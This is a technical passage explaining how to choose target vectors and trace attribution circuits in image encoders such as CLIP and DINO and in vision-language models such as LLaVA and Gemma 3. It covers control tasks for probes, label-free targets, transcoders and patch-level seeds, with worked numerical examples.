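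Errors in real maps are probably systematic. If DINO hardly encodes the words written in a picture, a map trained to predict CLIP's embedding will rely on whatever tends to appear with them. Tracing the vector for "a sign that reads pizza" may then lead to features for food. One can check for this by correlating $t_c \cdot Fe$ with $t_c \cdot z_{\text{CLIP}}$ on new pictures, separately for each prompt to be traced.

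The maps seem good enough to be useful for broad concepts. On Waterbirds, Balasubramanian and colleagues selected ten components per model that scored high for location but not for birds, and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO and from 96.7% to 97.8% for DINOv2.

### Control tasks

A probe can reach high accuracy because the encoder represents the class or because the probe itself learned the task. The second can happen even with a linear head. DINO's base model outputs 768 numbers per image, so a linear head trained on fewer than 768 images can usually fit any two-way labelling of them perfectly, including a random one.

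In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a second probe of the same design on random labels, and called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. In their experiments on a language model, every occurrence of a word got the same random label, so a probe could succeed on new sentences by memorising words. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

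The simplest control for an image probe is to shuffle the labels among the pictures. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the labels in its own data ten times and averages the results. But photographs, unlike words, don't recur in new contexts, so a head that memorised shuffled labels will score near chance on new pictures. Its accuracy on the training pictures is then the informative number. Assigning random labels to groups of pictures follows Hewitt and Liang's design more closely. For a bird detector trained on ImageNet, this means labelling a random set of classes as "birds" and testing on new pictures from the same classes.

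A second control can rule out a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state will succeed, which depends partly on where in the text the state comes from. The control shuffles labels only among states from the same position, so position can't explain a probe's advantage over its control. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarly, if most of the heron photographs come from one website, one could shuffle labels within each website.

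Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although its other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. That assumption is also doubtful for images, because a good encoder separates the ImageNet classes so well that a linear head can pick out almost any group of them. High accuracy on the bird control would partly reflect that separation.

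The control probe's weight vector can also be a target for tracing. One can trace it on the same heron photograph and compare the features with those from the real probe. Features that rank high in both graphs are probably active and influential for many directions in the embedding, so their presence in the heron graph is weak evidence that they are related to herons.

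## Targets built from embeddings without labels

A researcher who has neither labels nor a text encoder can still get a target vector from the embeddings or from the encoder's internal features. These targets work with any encoder. Their main weakness is that the vector's direction is unlabeled, so the researcher can easily trace something other than what they intended.

### The picture's own embedding

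The simplest choice is the embedding of the picture being explained. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, make a copy $e_0$ of this embedding, hold the copy fixed and explain

$$s = e_0 \cdot e, \qquad w = e_0 .$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt an idea from classifiers. A classifier's whole output can be explained by averaging the attributions for every class, weighted by the class probabilities. If the attribution method is linear in its target, this is equivalent to explaining one number, the sum of the outputs weighted by their current values. For an embedding, they use the same sum, with each coordinate weighted by its own current value. Tracing through a local replacement model is linear in this sense, so the target needs only one backward pass.

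The contributions add up to the squared length of the embedding, apart from constants. In the earlier example, where features A, B and C add $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to give $e = (3,2)$, the contributions are 6, 2 and 5, for a total of 13.

A gradient-based trace can't use the full cosine between an image's embedding and itself, because that cosine is already 1, the highest possible value, so the gradient and every contribution are zero. It should use the dot product or hold the embedding lengths fixed. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, RELAX, that does use this cosine but avoids the problem by masking parts of the image and measuring how the cosine changes.

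Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the target on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels or time steps with baseline values, the embedding moved much further than when they replaced random ones. The highest-ranked inputs therefore influence the embedding, but the test doesn't show whether they distinguish one picture from another.

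The formula gives a reason to doubt that they do. Suppose that the features account for the whole embedding, and that feature $i$, with activation $a_i$, adds $a_i v_i$ to it. The feature's contribution is then

$$a_i v_i \cdot e_0 = \|a_i v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} a_i a_j\, v_i \cdot v_j .$$

The first term grows with the square of the vector's length, so doubling what a feature adds quadruples this term, even if the feature is just as active on every other image. CLIP's image embeddings have much in common. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between them, which implies that, for embeddings of unit length, an average of about 47% of the total goes to the component that all images share.

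### Subtracting the average picture

Subtracting the dataset's mean embedding $\mu$ from the target vector removes this shared component:

$$w = e_0 - \mu .$$

This vector is also the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|e-\mu\|^2$ at the picture, so the trace shows what makes the picture differ from an average one. If $\mu = (3,1)$ in the example, $w$ becomes $(0,1)$. A's contribution falls from 6 to 0 because the picture's first coordinate equals the average, and B and C contribute 1 each.

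A feature that is equally active on every picture can still receive credit. B might add $(0,1)$ to every embedding in the dataset, in which case it doesn't explain why this picture is unusual. To remove it, one can also subtract the feature's mean activation $\bar a_i$ and compute

$$(a_i - \bar a_i)\,(v_i \cdot w).$$

B's contribution is then zero, and C's is still 1 if C is normally inactive. These centred contributions add up to $\|e_0 - \mu\|^2$ if attention patterns and normalisation scales don't vary between pictures. In practice the patterns and scales do vary, so the sum will only approximate this value.

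The result also depends on which dataset's mean is subtracted. Subtracting the ImageNet mean from the embedding of a heron photograph leaves most of the information that identifies the bird as a heron, whereas subtracting the mean of a collection of heron photographs removes that information and leaves the pose, lighting and background.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect of the subtraction, using 1,500 random training pictures for the mean. They restored pixels to a blurred copy of each picture in groups, in order of attribution. At each step, a linear classifier estimated the probability of the correct class. The insertion score is the average of these probabilities, and higher is better. On ImageNet, with the self-supervised encoder SimCLR, the subtraction raised the score from 0.396 to 0.424 with RISE, a masking method, and from 0.362 to 0.377 with integrated gradients. It also helped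 on X-rays, but on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 the score changed by at most 0.002 with any of three attribution methods.

### One coordinate at a time

*Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) computes a separate attribution map for every coordinate of the embedding, then combines the maps by their mean, mean absolute value or variance, which avoids choosing a direction. The paper uses convolutional networks, but the same procedure is possible with transcoder features.

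In a linear trace, averaging over the embedding's entries is equivalent to using a target vector with the same value in every entry. Bertolini and colleagues warn that positive and negative attributions can cancel. DINO has a further problem because its final layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries. If its learned gains $\gamma$ were all equal, the embedding's entries would have the same sum for every image, and the seed vector would be zero. With unequal gains, the seed is proportional to $\gamma$ minus its average, so the trace depends entirely on differences between the gains.

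Absolute values can't cancel, but they depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the example's embedding space by 45 degrees changes the coordinates of A from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.41, -1.41)$, and those of C from $(1,1)$ to $(1.41, 0)$:

| Feature | Mean absolute value, original axes | Mean absolute value, rotated axes | Own embedding, either axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.41 | 6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.71 | 2 |
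| C | 1 | 0.71 | 5 |

A and C tie before the rotation, but afterwards A scores twice as high as C. Rotating CLIP's image and text embeddings together doesn't change any of its similarity scores, so it shouldn't change the circuit either. The own-embedding target gives the same circuit after a rotation because rotations preserve dot products. The variance target gives nearly the same circuit, because when a feature's contributions to the coordinates average near zero, their variance is roughly the squared length of $a_i v_i$ divided by the number of coordinates.

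Bertolini and colleagues suggest using absolute values to find what doesn't affect an embedding. A feature whose mean absolute contribution is zero affects no coordinate. The own-embedding target can't show this, because it also gives zero to a feature that moves the embedding at right angles to $e_0$. The length $\|a_i v_i\|$ works too, and it doesn't depend on the axes. For features in earlier layers, however, either measure takes one backward pass per coordinate, which is 512 passes for CLIP's base model.

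Looking at individual coordinates is unlikely to help, even in networks trained to make each coordinate represent a separate property. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 such autoencoders on each of two datasets and examined the one whose coordinates had the least similar attribution maps. Some coordinates responded to one picture but not to a similar one, and several focused on the same part of a picture. On a dataset of simple shapes, training that pushed harder for separate properties tended to produce more similar maps, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Separate properties can have similar maps because a network can compute, for example, both a shape's position and its size from its edges.

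### Similarity to a reference

The target vector can also come from other pictures. In COCOA, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, the researcher chooses a set of reference pictures, the corpus $C$, and a set to compare them with, the foil $F$:

$$w = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{e_c}{\|e_c\|} - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \frac{e_f}{\|e_f\|} .$$

The value to explain is the dot product of $w$ with the picture's embedding scaled to unit length. This is close to a contrast between two class prototypes, except that each reference embedding is also scaled to unit length, so longer embeddings don't count for more. The corpus can be a class, a single photograph, the top results of an image search or every picture from one camera.

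The corpus and the foil determine which features count as evidence. If we use a single reference with embedding $(1,3)$ and skip the scaling to unit length, A, B and C in the example contribute 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting the dataset mean $(3,1)$ gives $w = (-2,2)$ and changes the contributions to −4, 2 and 0, so C, previously the largest contributor, no longer contributes.

Lin and colleagues compared targets with and without each part. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with the self-supervised encoder SimSiam and the masking method RISE. The scores measure the classifier's average probability for the corpus's class as pixels are restored (insertion, higher is better) or removed (deletion, lower is better):

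| Target | Insertion, same class | Deletion, same class | Insertion, other class | Deletion, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own embedding | 0.630 | 0.283 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| Own embedding minus foil | 0.632 | 0.279 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| Corpus | 0.588 | 0.314 | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.663 | 0.256 | 0.107 | 0.031 |
| Random order of pixels | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

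When the corpus came from another class, the own-embedding target did worse than ranking pixels at random. In a picture of a dog, it ranks the dog's pixels first, which doesn't help explain what makes the picture resemble cats. When the classes matched, the corpus target did worse than the own-embedding target until the team subtracted the foil. COCOA was best in nearly all of their comparisons. One exception was integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, where its insertion score for matching classes was 0.386, against 0.403 for the own-embedding target.

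Each corpus in these tests consisted of 100 pictures from one class, so the references depended on labels. Results were similar with 20 or more pictures, and a single picture could work well. Lin and colleagues point out that COCOA can't explain a corpus that the encoder has learned nothing about. This problem isn't visible in a trace, which returns a ranked list of features for any nonzero $w$.

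#### Two views of one picture

The reference can also be another version of the same picture. Lin and colleagues used each original as the corpus for its cropped, recoloured, rotated and otherwise altered versions, with 1,500 random ImageNet pictures as the foil. For a photograph of an English springer, the heat maps highlighted the dog's face in the original and in every version that a classifier using SimCLR's embeddings labelled correctly. They highlighted the dog's body in a rotated version that the classifier mislabelled as a llama.

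Nishankar and colleagues use a picture's mirror image as the reference and trace the cosine between the two embeddings, with their lengths held fixed and no foil. If the cosine is 0.95, the target vector is only about 18 degrees from the picture's own embedding, so the trace will pick out much the same features as one that targets that embedding. Subtracting the dataset mean from the reference makes the target more likely to isolate what stays the same under mirroring.

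They applied it to six base-size vision transformers trained in different ways, and concluded that the training objective, rather than the architecture, determines what a model uses as evidence. But all six models have the same architecture, so the comparison doesn't show how much architecture matters.

In another experiment, the team fixed a caption and used its cosine similarity with the image in CLIP as the attribution target. Photographs of a koala, a panda and an owl scored between 0.31 and 0.33 with the right captions, and 0.19 or 0.20 with "a photo of a car". The wrong caption produced more than half the score of the right one, so a foil is worth including with text references too.

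The results in the paper that introduced HiLRP also show why one should check whether the attributions add up to the target. The paper tested an existing attribution method, without the additional rules that these architectures need, on five transformers that reduce the picture's resolution in stages. The attributions added up to zero on four of the networks and to 3.08 times the target on the fifth, although the highest-ranked pixel fell on the object in at least 80% of pictures. With HiLRP, they added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 times the target. A label-free target often leaves no object to compare the heat map with, so the sum may be the only sign of an error.

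### When both pictures vary

A fixed reference leaves out half of a comparison. If a search engine returns one heron photograph for another, a trace with the second photograph fixed shows which features of the first produced the match, but not what they matched. Let the features of the first picture add the vectors $d_i$ to its embedding and those of the second add $d'_j$ to its own. Leaving out biases and errors, the dot product is

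$$e \cdot e' = \sum_i \sum_j d_i \cdot d'_j .$$

This score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each embedding when the other is held fixed. Each of its terms belongs to a pair of features, one from each image, and computing these terms is called second-order attribution.

Suppose the second picture's embedding is $(1,3)$, the sum of $(0,2)$ from B and $(1,1)$ from C. B is twice as active as in the first picture, and A is inactive.

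| First picture | B in the second picture | C in the second picture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 9 |

An ordinary trace with the second picture fixed gives only the last column. The full table also shows that A's contribution of 2 comes entirely from its overlap with C in the second picture.

Letting both pictures vary and multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the row totals and the column totals as contributions. They add up to 18, twice the score, because each pair appears once in a row and once in a column. The same double counting makes C's row and column totals add up to more than the effect of removing C. Removing C from both pictures leaves $(2,1)$ and $(0,2)$, whose dot product is 2, so the score falls by 7. C's totals add up to 9 because both include the pair of C with C, which is worth 2.

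The method extends to earlier layers if $d_i$ is everything that a feature adds to the embedding along the frozen paths. Computing these vectors takes 512 backward passes per picture, one for each coordinate of CLIP's embedding. Each pair then needs only a dot product. If one input is a caption, the second set of features comes from the text encoder, and the table can link picture features to words.

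With 1,000 features in each picture, the table has a million entries, and pairs of features that are active on most pictures can fill the top ranks. Subtracting mean activations for both pictures reduces the number of such pairs near the top. One can then keep the pairs with the largest entries and trace each of their features further back as an ordinary target.

### Dictionary features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders provide another source of label-free targets. One can choose a feature near the output and trace its input before the activation function,

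$$h_k = f_{\text{enc}}^{\,k} \cdot x + b_k .$$

If the dictionary was trained on the class token's final state, its encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}^{\,k}$ is already the seed vector and doesn't need to be carried back through the normalisation and projection. If the dictionary was trained on the embedding, the encoder vector is the target vector $w$. The graphs in *DifFRACT* start from features in this way.

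Tracing a feature's encoder vector explains why the feature fired, while tracing its decoder vector explains what else pushed the embedding in the direction to which the feature writes. Suppose a feature has the encoder vector $(1,-1)$ and a bias of −0.5. Its input from the example's embedding is $3 - 2 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so it fires, and A, B and C contribute 2, −1 and 0. If its decoder vector is $(1,0)$, tracing that vector instead gives contributions of 2, 0 and 1.

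Neither trace covers the competition between features in a dictionary that keeps only the $k$ strongest. A feature can drop out because others became stronger, even if its own input hasn't changed.

A graph traced from a feature is only as interpretable as the feature, and it can't account for variation in the embedding that no feature represents. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of geographic locations from several encoders. With about 20 active features per location, the autoencoders explained at least 92% of the variance in SatCLIP and Climplicit embeddings. For GeoCLIP, they explained 52% on locations spread evenly over land and 65% on places that people visit, so feature targets would miss 35% to 48% of the variance in its embeddings.

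Features from the same dictionary also differed in quality. Some responded to a single kind of place, such as rainforest in the Amazon basin or desert in Australia. One responded to both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, and others to unrelated landscapes around the world. A few of the features whose examples looked most alike responded to image artefacts in satellite pictures of Greenland. A feature's strongest examples are therefore worth checking before tracing it, as are some weaker ones, because the picture being explained may activate the feature only slightly.

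Choosing the feature also requires a rule. The strongest feature on an image may be strong on every image, which is the same problem as with the own-embedding target. Ranking features by how far their activation on the image exceeds their average activation across images is less likely to select such a feature.

### A projection score for layers

Chatzoudis and colleagues use a label-free target to rank layers instead of features. Let $c_{i \to j}$ be what the features of layer $i$ add to a cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction $\hat y_j$ of the MLP output at layer $j$. The team projects each of these vectors onto the whole reconstruction. For one token, the score of layer $i$ is

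$$\frac{c_{i \to j} \cdot \hat y_j}{\|\hat y_j\|^2} .$$

This is the own-embedding target with $\hat y_j$ in place of $e_0$ and the scores divided so that they sum to 1. If three layers contribute $(3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, the reconstruction is $(4,2)$ and the scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A negative score means the layer partly opposes the others.

The score doesn't decompose the embedding, because $\hat y_j$ is the output of one MLP and the class token's final state also contains what the attention sublayers and the other MLPs added. A layer could account for most of the last MLP's output by writing in directions that the projection discards. The score also doesn't subtract an average, so output that is the same for every picture increases it too.

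#### How well the transcoders reproduce CLIP

The scores describe the transcoder's reconstruction, so they depend on its accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and COCO for two versions of CLIP's base model, with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the original MLP outputs and explained 85% to 95% of their variance. The model with smaller patches was generally easier to reproduce, which the team suggests is because each patch contains less information. For the 32-pixel model on CIFAR-100, the best variant explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers, but only about 86% in the eighth to tenth.

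Replacing the MLP outputs in all layers and at every token reduced zero-shot accuracy on COCO and ImageNet-100 too, not only on CIFAR-100. The figures for the 32-pixel model are:

| Dataset | Original | All layers, class token only | All layers, all tokens | Last five layers, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.74% | 51.12% | 62.08% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 43.36% | 39.12% | 43.10% |
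| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.86% | 68.90% | 80.44% |

Most of the damage came from patch tokens in the earlier layers. When the team replaced everything, per-layer transcoders copied CLIP slightly more accurately than cross-layer ones, with 53.89%, 39.54% and 70.10%. Cross-layer transcoders are still the ones to use here because they provide the vectors $c_{i \to j}$.

Individual predictions can also change while accuracy stays about the same. On CIFAR-100, replacing all layers at the class token changed the predicted class for 10.4% of pictures but hardly changed accuracy, because it corrected about as many errors as it introduced.

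#### Class token and patch tokens

At patch tokens, each layer's MLP output came mainly from that layer's own features, with some credit to neighbouring layers and the first layer. At the class token, credit was spread over many layers, and several early layers scored as high as the layer's own features or higher. The team suggests that this spread makes the class token less sensitive to errors in any one layer, which would fit the accuracies above.

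They also conclude that the final class token combines information from many layers rather than coming primarily from the last MLP. This is plausible, but the scores can't establish it, because they divide up the last MLP's output and don't measure how much of the class token comes from that output.

To get an idea of what each layer contributes, the team looked up the training pictures with the most similar sparse features at that layer. For the class token of a surfing photograph, the early layers returned pictures with similar colours and layout, and the deepest layers returned other pictures of surfing. Pictures found this way could also serve as a COCOA corpus that requires no labels.

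### Do the highest-scoring layers affect classification?

There is no mathematical reason why the rankings should agree. In the example with scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, suppose the seed vector for a contrast between two classes is $(0,1)$. The three layers then contribute 0, 1 and 1 to the contrast, so the layer that ranks first has no effect on the decision. The rankings agree only to the extent that the seed vector aligns with the MLP's output.

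The removal test by Chatzoudis and colleagues, mentioned earlier, bears on this question. Besides removing the contribution of each picture's top-ranked layer from the last MLP's reconstruction, they tried keeping only the top four of the 12 layers. The results for the class token were:

| Dataset | Full reconstruction | Without the top layer | Top four layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31% | 59.91% | 60.72% |
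| COCO | 43.26% | 42.78% | 43.00% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54% | 74.86% | 80.48% |

On ImageNet-100, removing one layer lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, while removing eight others had almost no effect. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, with layers ranked over all tokens, accuracy was 59.96% with only the top four layers and 59.68% without the top one, so removing the eight lowest-ranked layers did nearly as much harm as removing the highest-ranked one.

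The test shows that the top layers' contributions matter to the classifier, but not that the score is a good way to find them. A layer with a high score usually adds a long vector, and removing a long vector is likely to disturb the class scores whatever its direction. Removing a random layer, or the one with the longest vector, for comparison would show whether the projection helps find the layers that matter. Replacing the top layer's contribution with its average over many pictures would also be more informative than deleting it, because deletion removes a constant part that the rest of the network may rely on. Another test would be to rank the layers by $c_{i \to j} \cdot q$, where $q$ is the seed vector for the contrast between the two highest-scoring classes, and check whether removing the top layer from that ranking does more damage.

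Another result from the same team suggests that the two rankings could differ noticeably. On CIFAR-100, they replaced the MLP outputs of the last five layers, either at the class token or at the patch tokens, and compared the new embeddings with the originals. Replacing the patch-token outputs changed the embedding less (average cosine with the original of 0.990, against 0.985 for the class token) but changed the predicted class for more images (15.0% against 9.5%). The smaller change evidently lay more in the directions that separate the classes, which a target along the embedding does not single out.

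## Tracing from what a downstream model reads

Chatbots that accept pictures often use CLIP or SigLIP as their image encoder. The chatbot's language model takes the encoder's output as part of its input, but it may never receive the embedding that CLIP compares with text prompts. To find out why a chatbot called a heron an egret, a researcher can choose a number that the language model computes and trace it back into the encoder.

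### What the language model receives

LLaVA, an open chatbot, combines CLIP with the language model Vicuna. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it with CLIP's patch tokens from before and after the last layer. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, was 90.92% with the earlier tokens and 89.96% with the later ones. They guess that the last layer focuses on global properties of the picture and the layer before it keeps more local detail.

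A connector then maps each patch token into the space of the language model's word vectors. Liu and colleagues used a single matrix, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer MLP, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA has 576 patch tokens.

Google's PaliGemma and Gemma 3 both use SigLIP as their image encoder. PaliGemma passes SigLIP's 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, depending on the version, through one linear layer (*PaliGemma*, 2024). Gemma 3 condenses each image into 256 vectors, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, that average pooling reduces the resulting 4,096 tokens to a 16-by-16 grid,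 and that a linear projection follows. Each image token in Gemma 3 is therefore computed from the average of 16 patch tokens.

Tracing from what a downstream model reads changes the readout site, and therefore the circuit. For LLaVA, the circuit excludes CLIP's last layer, its final normalisation and the projection $P$. The class token matters only where patch tokens attend to it in earlier layers. Gemma 3 keeps SigLIP's last layer but skips the attention pooling that produces SigLIP's own embedding.

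In exchange, patch features now contribute directly to the target. In LLaVA, the connector receives patch vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer, so a patch feature in that layer can matter even if the class token doesn't attend to that patch. Features in directions that $P$ discards can matter too. Patch features also contribute directly when segmentation and depth heads take DINO's patch tokens as input.

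The trace therefore depends on transcoders at the patch tokens, where Chatzoudis and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's MLP outputs did the most damage. The graphs are also large, since a single layer of Gemma 3's encoder would have 262,144 active features at 64 per patch. Transcoders trained on the public SigLIP may not fit Gemma 3's encoder, because Google fine-tuned that encoder on visual-assistant data. LLaVA uses CLIP's original weights, which Liu and colleagues kept frozen.

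### One seed vector per image token

The first step is to choose a scalar $y$ in the language model. For a prompt that ends "The bird in this picture is a", $y$ could be the logit for "heron" minus the logit for "egret". As with text prompts, the subtraction removes features that raise the logits of bird names in general. Names that span several tokens need more than one trace. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used two for a sea otter, one for "sea" and one for the token after it.

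Next, one differentiates $y$ back through the language model to each image token $h_j$, which gives a gradient $g_j$. Let $z_p$ be the encoder's output at patch $p$ and $W$ the matrix of a linear connector. The target vectors are then

$$w_p = W^{\top} g_p \;\;\text{(LLaVA)}, \qquad w_p = \tfrac{1}{16}\,W^{\top} g_{j(p)} \;\;\text{(Gemma 3)},$$

where $j(p)$ is the image token that contains patch $p$. If the connector also normalises the tokens, one can freeze the scale, as with $\sigma$ in the encoder. For LLaVA-1.5, the connector's local derivative at each patch replaces $W$.

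In LLaVA, $w_p$ is the seed vector because the model reads the patch activations without a final normalisation. In Gemma 3, the seed vector is $w_p$ carried back through SigLIP's final normalisation, using each patch's own $\sigma$. In both cases, a feature's direct contribution at a patch is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with that patch's seed vector.

The encoder doesn't need hundreds of separate traces. One can hold all the target vectors constant, compute

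$$s = \sum_p w_p \cdot z_p,$$

and trace this sum as a single target.

The formula for Gemma 3 also shows what pooling discards. All 16 patches pooled into an image token have the same $w_p$, so if a feature raises the encoder's output at one patch and lowers it by the same amount at a neighbour in the same block, the two effects cancel for every question. The linear projection need not lose anything more, because it maps 1,152 numbers to 2,560 in the 4-billion-parameter model.

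### How the question changes the seeds

The encoder in these models processes the picture without access to the question, so its feature activations and the edges between them are the same whether the user asks "What bird is this?" or "Is the water calm?" about a given picture. Only the seed vectors change. The first question should give large seeds at patches that help identify the bird, and the second at patches that show the water.

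Rewording a question can change the seeds even if the meaning stays the same. For "Is this a heron?", the target is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and some features may push the model towards "yes" whatever the question. To remove their influence, one can ask "Is this an egret?" about the same picture and subtract the second set of seeds from the first. This works because the encoder outputs are the same for both questions.

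The order of the picture and question also matters. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA with the question sometimes before the picture and sometimes after it. In Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a question placed after the picture can affect what later positions take from the image tokens but not how the model processes those tokens. A question placed before the picture can affect both, so comparisons between questions should keep the order fixed.

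If the answer doesn't depend on the picture, the seeds should contribute almost nothing. But a pruning rule based on proportions still returns a circuit, because it divides up whatever influence there is, however small. One should therefore check how large the contributions are before normalising them, and whether $y$ changes when a blank image replaces the picture.

### Where the linear approximation is weakest

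The gradient through the language model describes the effect of small changes, but removing a feature can be a large change. Suppose a unit in the connector outputs $\text{ReLU}(u - 2)$, and one feature supplies all of $u = 3$. The output is 1 and its derivative with respect to $u$ is 1, so multiplying the derivative by the feature's contribution gives an attribution of 3. Removing the feature lowers the output by only 1. LLaVA-1.5's connector contains a nonlinear step, and every layer of the language model adds another MLP.

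One remedy is to put transcoders in the language model too and freeze its attention patterns and normalisation scales. The trace is then linear from the logits to the encoder, and error nodes account for what the transcoders miss. Another is to average the gradient at several points between the encoder's output $z_p^0$ for a blank picture and its output $z_p$ for the real one. With enough points, the averaged target vectors $\bar w_p$ satisfy

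$$\sum_p \bar w_p \cdot (z_p - z_p^0) = y - y^0,$$

where $y^0$ is the score for the blank picture. The contributions then explain the difference between the two pictures. To carry this into the encoder, one has to subtract what each feature contributes on the blank picture.

Freezing attention makes the sums exact but leaves out how the language model selects patches. If the question is "What colour is the bird on the left?", attention has to pick out the right bird. A trace with frozen attention can show that grey plumage at those patches raised the logit for "grey", but it gives no credit to features that drew attention there. An ordinary gradient includes small changes in the attention weights, so computing the seeds with and without freezing gives some idea of how much selection matters. The gradient doesn't cover large changes, such as attention moving to the other bird.

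Models that write out their reasoning before answering pose another problem, because the image may influence the answer mainly through that written reasoning. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), direct attribution from the answer ranked the relevant patch, which showed a cap, 164th out of 176. Following the strongest path through the intermediate reasoning tokens raised it to 51st. One can therefore find the reasoning words that affected the answer and use their logits as targets.

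### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3

Two studies from 2026 trace circuits in the 4-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. Both stop at the image tokens, so they explain what the language model does with SigLIP's output but not how SigLIP computed it.

#### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* trained one transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers, keeping the 48 strongest features per token. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors and used 144,000 text passages and 216,000 images with captions or questions. In every layer, these transcoders reconstructed their own data better than transcoders trained only on text reconstructed theirs.

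The graphs use the same limits on output tokens and features as Hanna and Ameisen's, and each takes about 20 minutes on one H100. The graphs' earliest nodes are token embeddings, including the 256 image tokens. The team ran SigLIP separately to make attention maps and used these to guess which part of a picture an image token represents. They report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

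Features that combine a visual concept with its verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20. In one test, the team gave the model a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", suppressed the Mars features and switched on features taken from the graph for a picture of Earth. The output changed to concepts related to Earth. This is evidence for the circuit, but the team ran the test with transcoders in place of the original MLPs and judged the results by inspection.

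A trace that stops at the image tokens may not show whether an error began in the image encoder or the language model. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, a model shown a picture of a six-fingered hand answered "5", and the logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits. The graph had a direct path from the image tokens through features for a hand and the number five to the output. The supplement reports no feature for six in the graph, although the main text describes features for six as suppressed. The team couldn't determine whether SigLIP had failed to represent the sixth finger or the language model had ignored it. They lean towards the first explanation because features for groups of three objects did appear when the model solved an addition problem.

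#### Patch scores

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained transcoders with 40,960 features per layer on 500 million tokens, keeping the 64 strongest. They describe this as 16 times the model's width, which gives 2,560, the width of Gemma's language model. Their scores therefore come from the language model, not from SigLIP. For a target logit $y$, they compute

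$$S = \sum_{l,i} a_i^{(l)}\,\Big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i,(l)} \cdot \nabla_{h^{(l)}}\, y\Big),$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the MLP output at layer $l$, and add up the terms for each image patch. An early feature that acts through a later one is counted at both layers, so the scores aren't shares of the logit. Assigning an image token's score to a square of the picture also assumes that the token mostly describes that square, although SigLIP's attention layers have already mixed information between patches.

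They tested the scores on captions for Flickr30K photographs by removing the 1, 5 or 10 highest-ranked patches. In their examples, the probability of the target word fell more with rankings from transcoders than with rankings from sparse autoencoders. They give no averages over a test set, so it is hard to judge how consistent the advantage is.

The team also paired pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top-ranked patches hardly changed the answer's probability, and the graphs had few connections between the image tokens and the output. The graphs are the more useful evidence, because if the answer doesn't depend on the picture, removing patches has little effect even if the method ranks them badly.

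Finally, they tested whether the shape of a graph could be used to detect hallucinations. They trained a classifier on five graph statistics, such as the average distance between connected tokens, using 150 answers, 100 of which were hallucinated. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their random baseline scored 0.55 rather than 0.5, which shows how noisy the measure is with so few examples.

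### Steering LLaVA through CLIP's features

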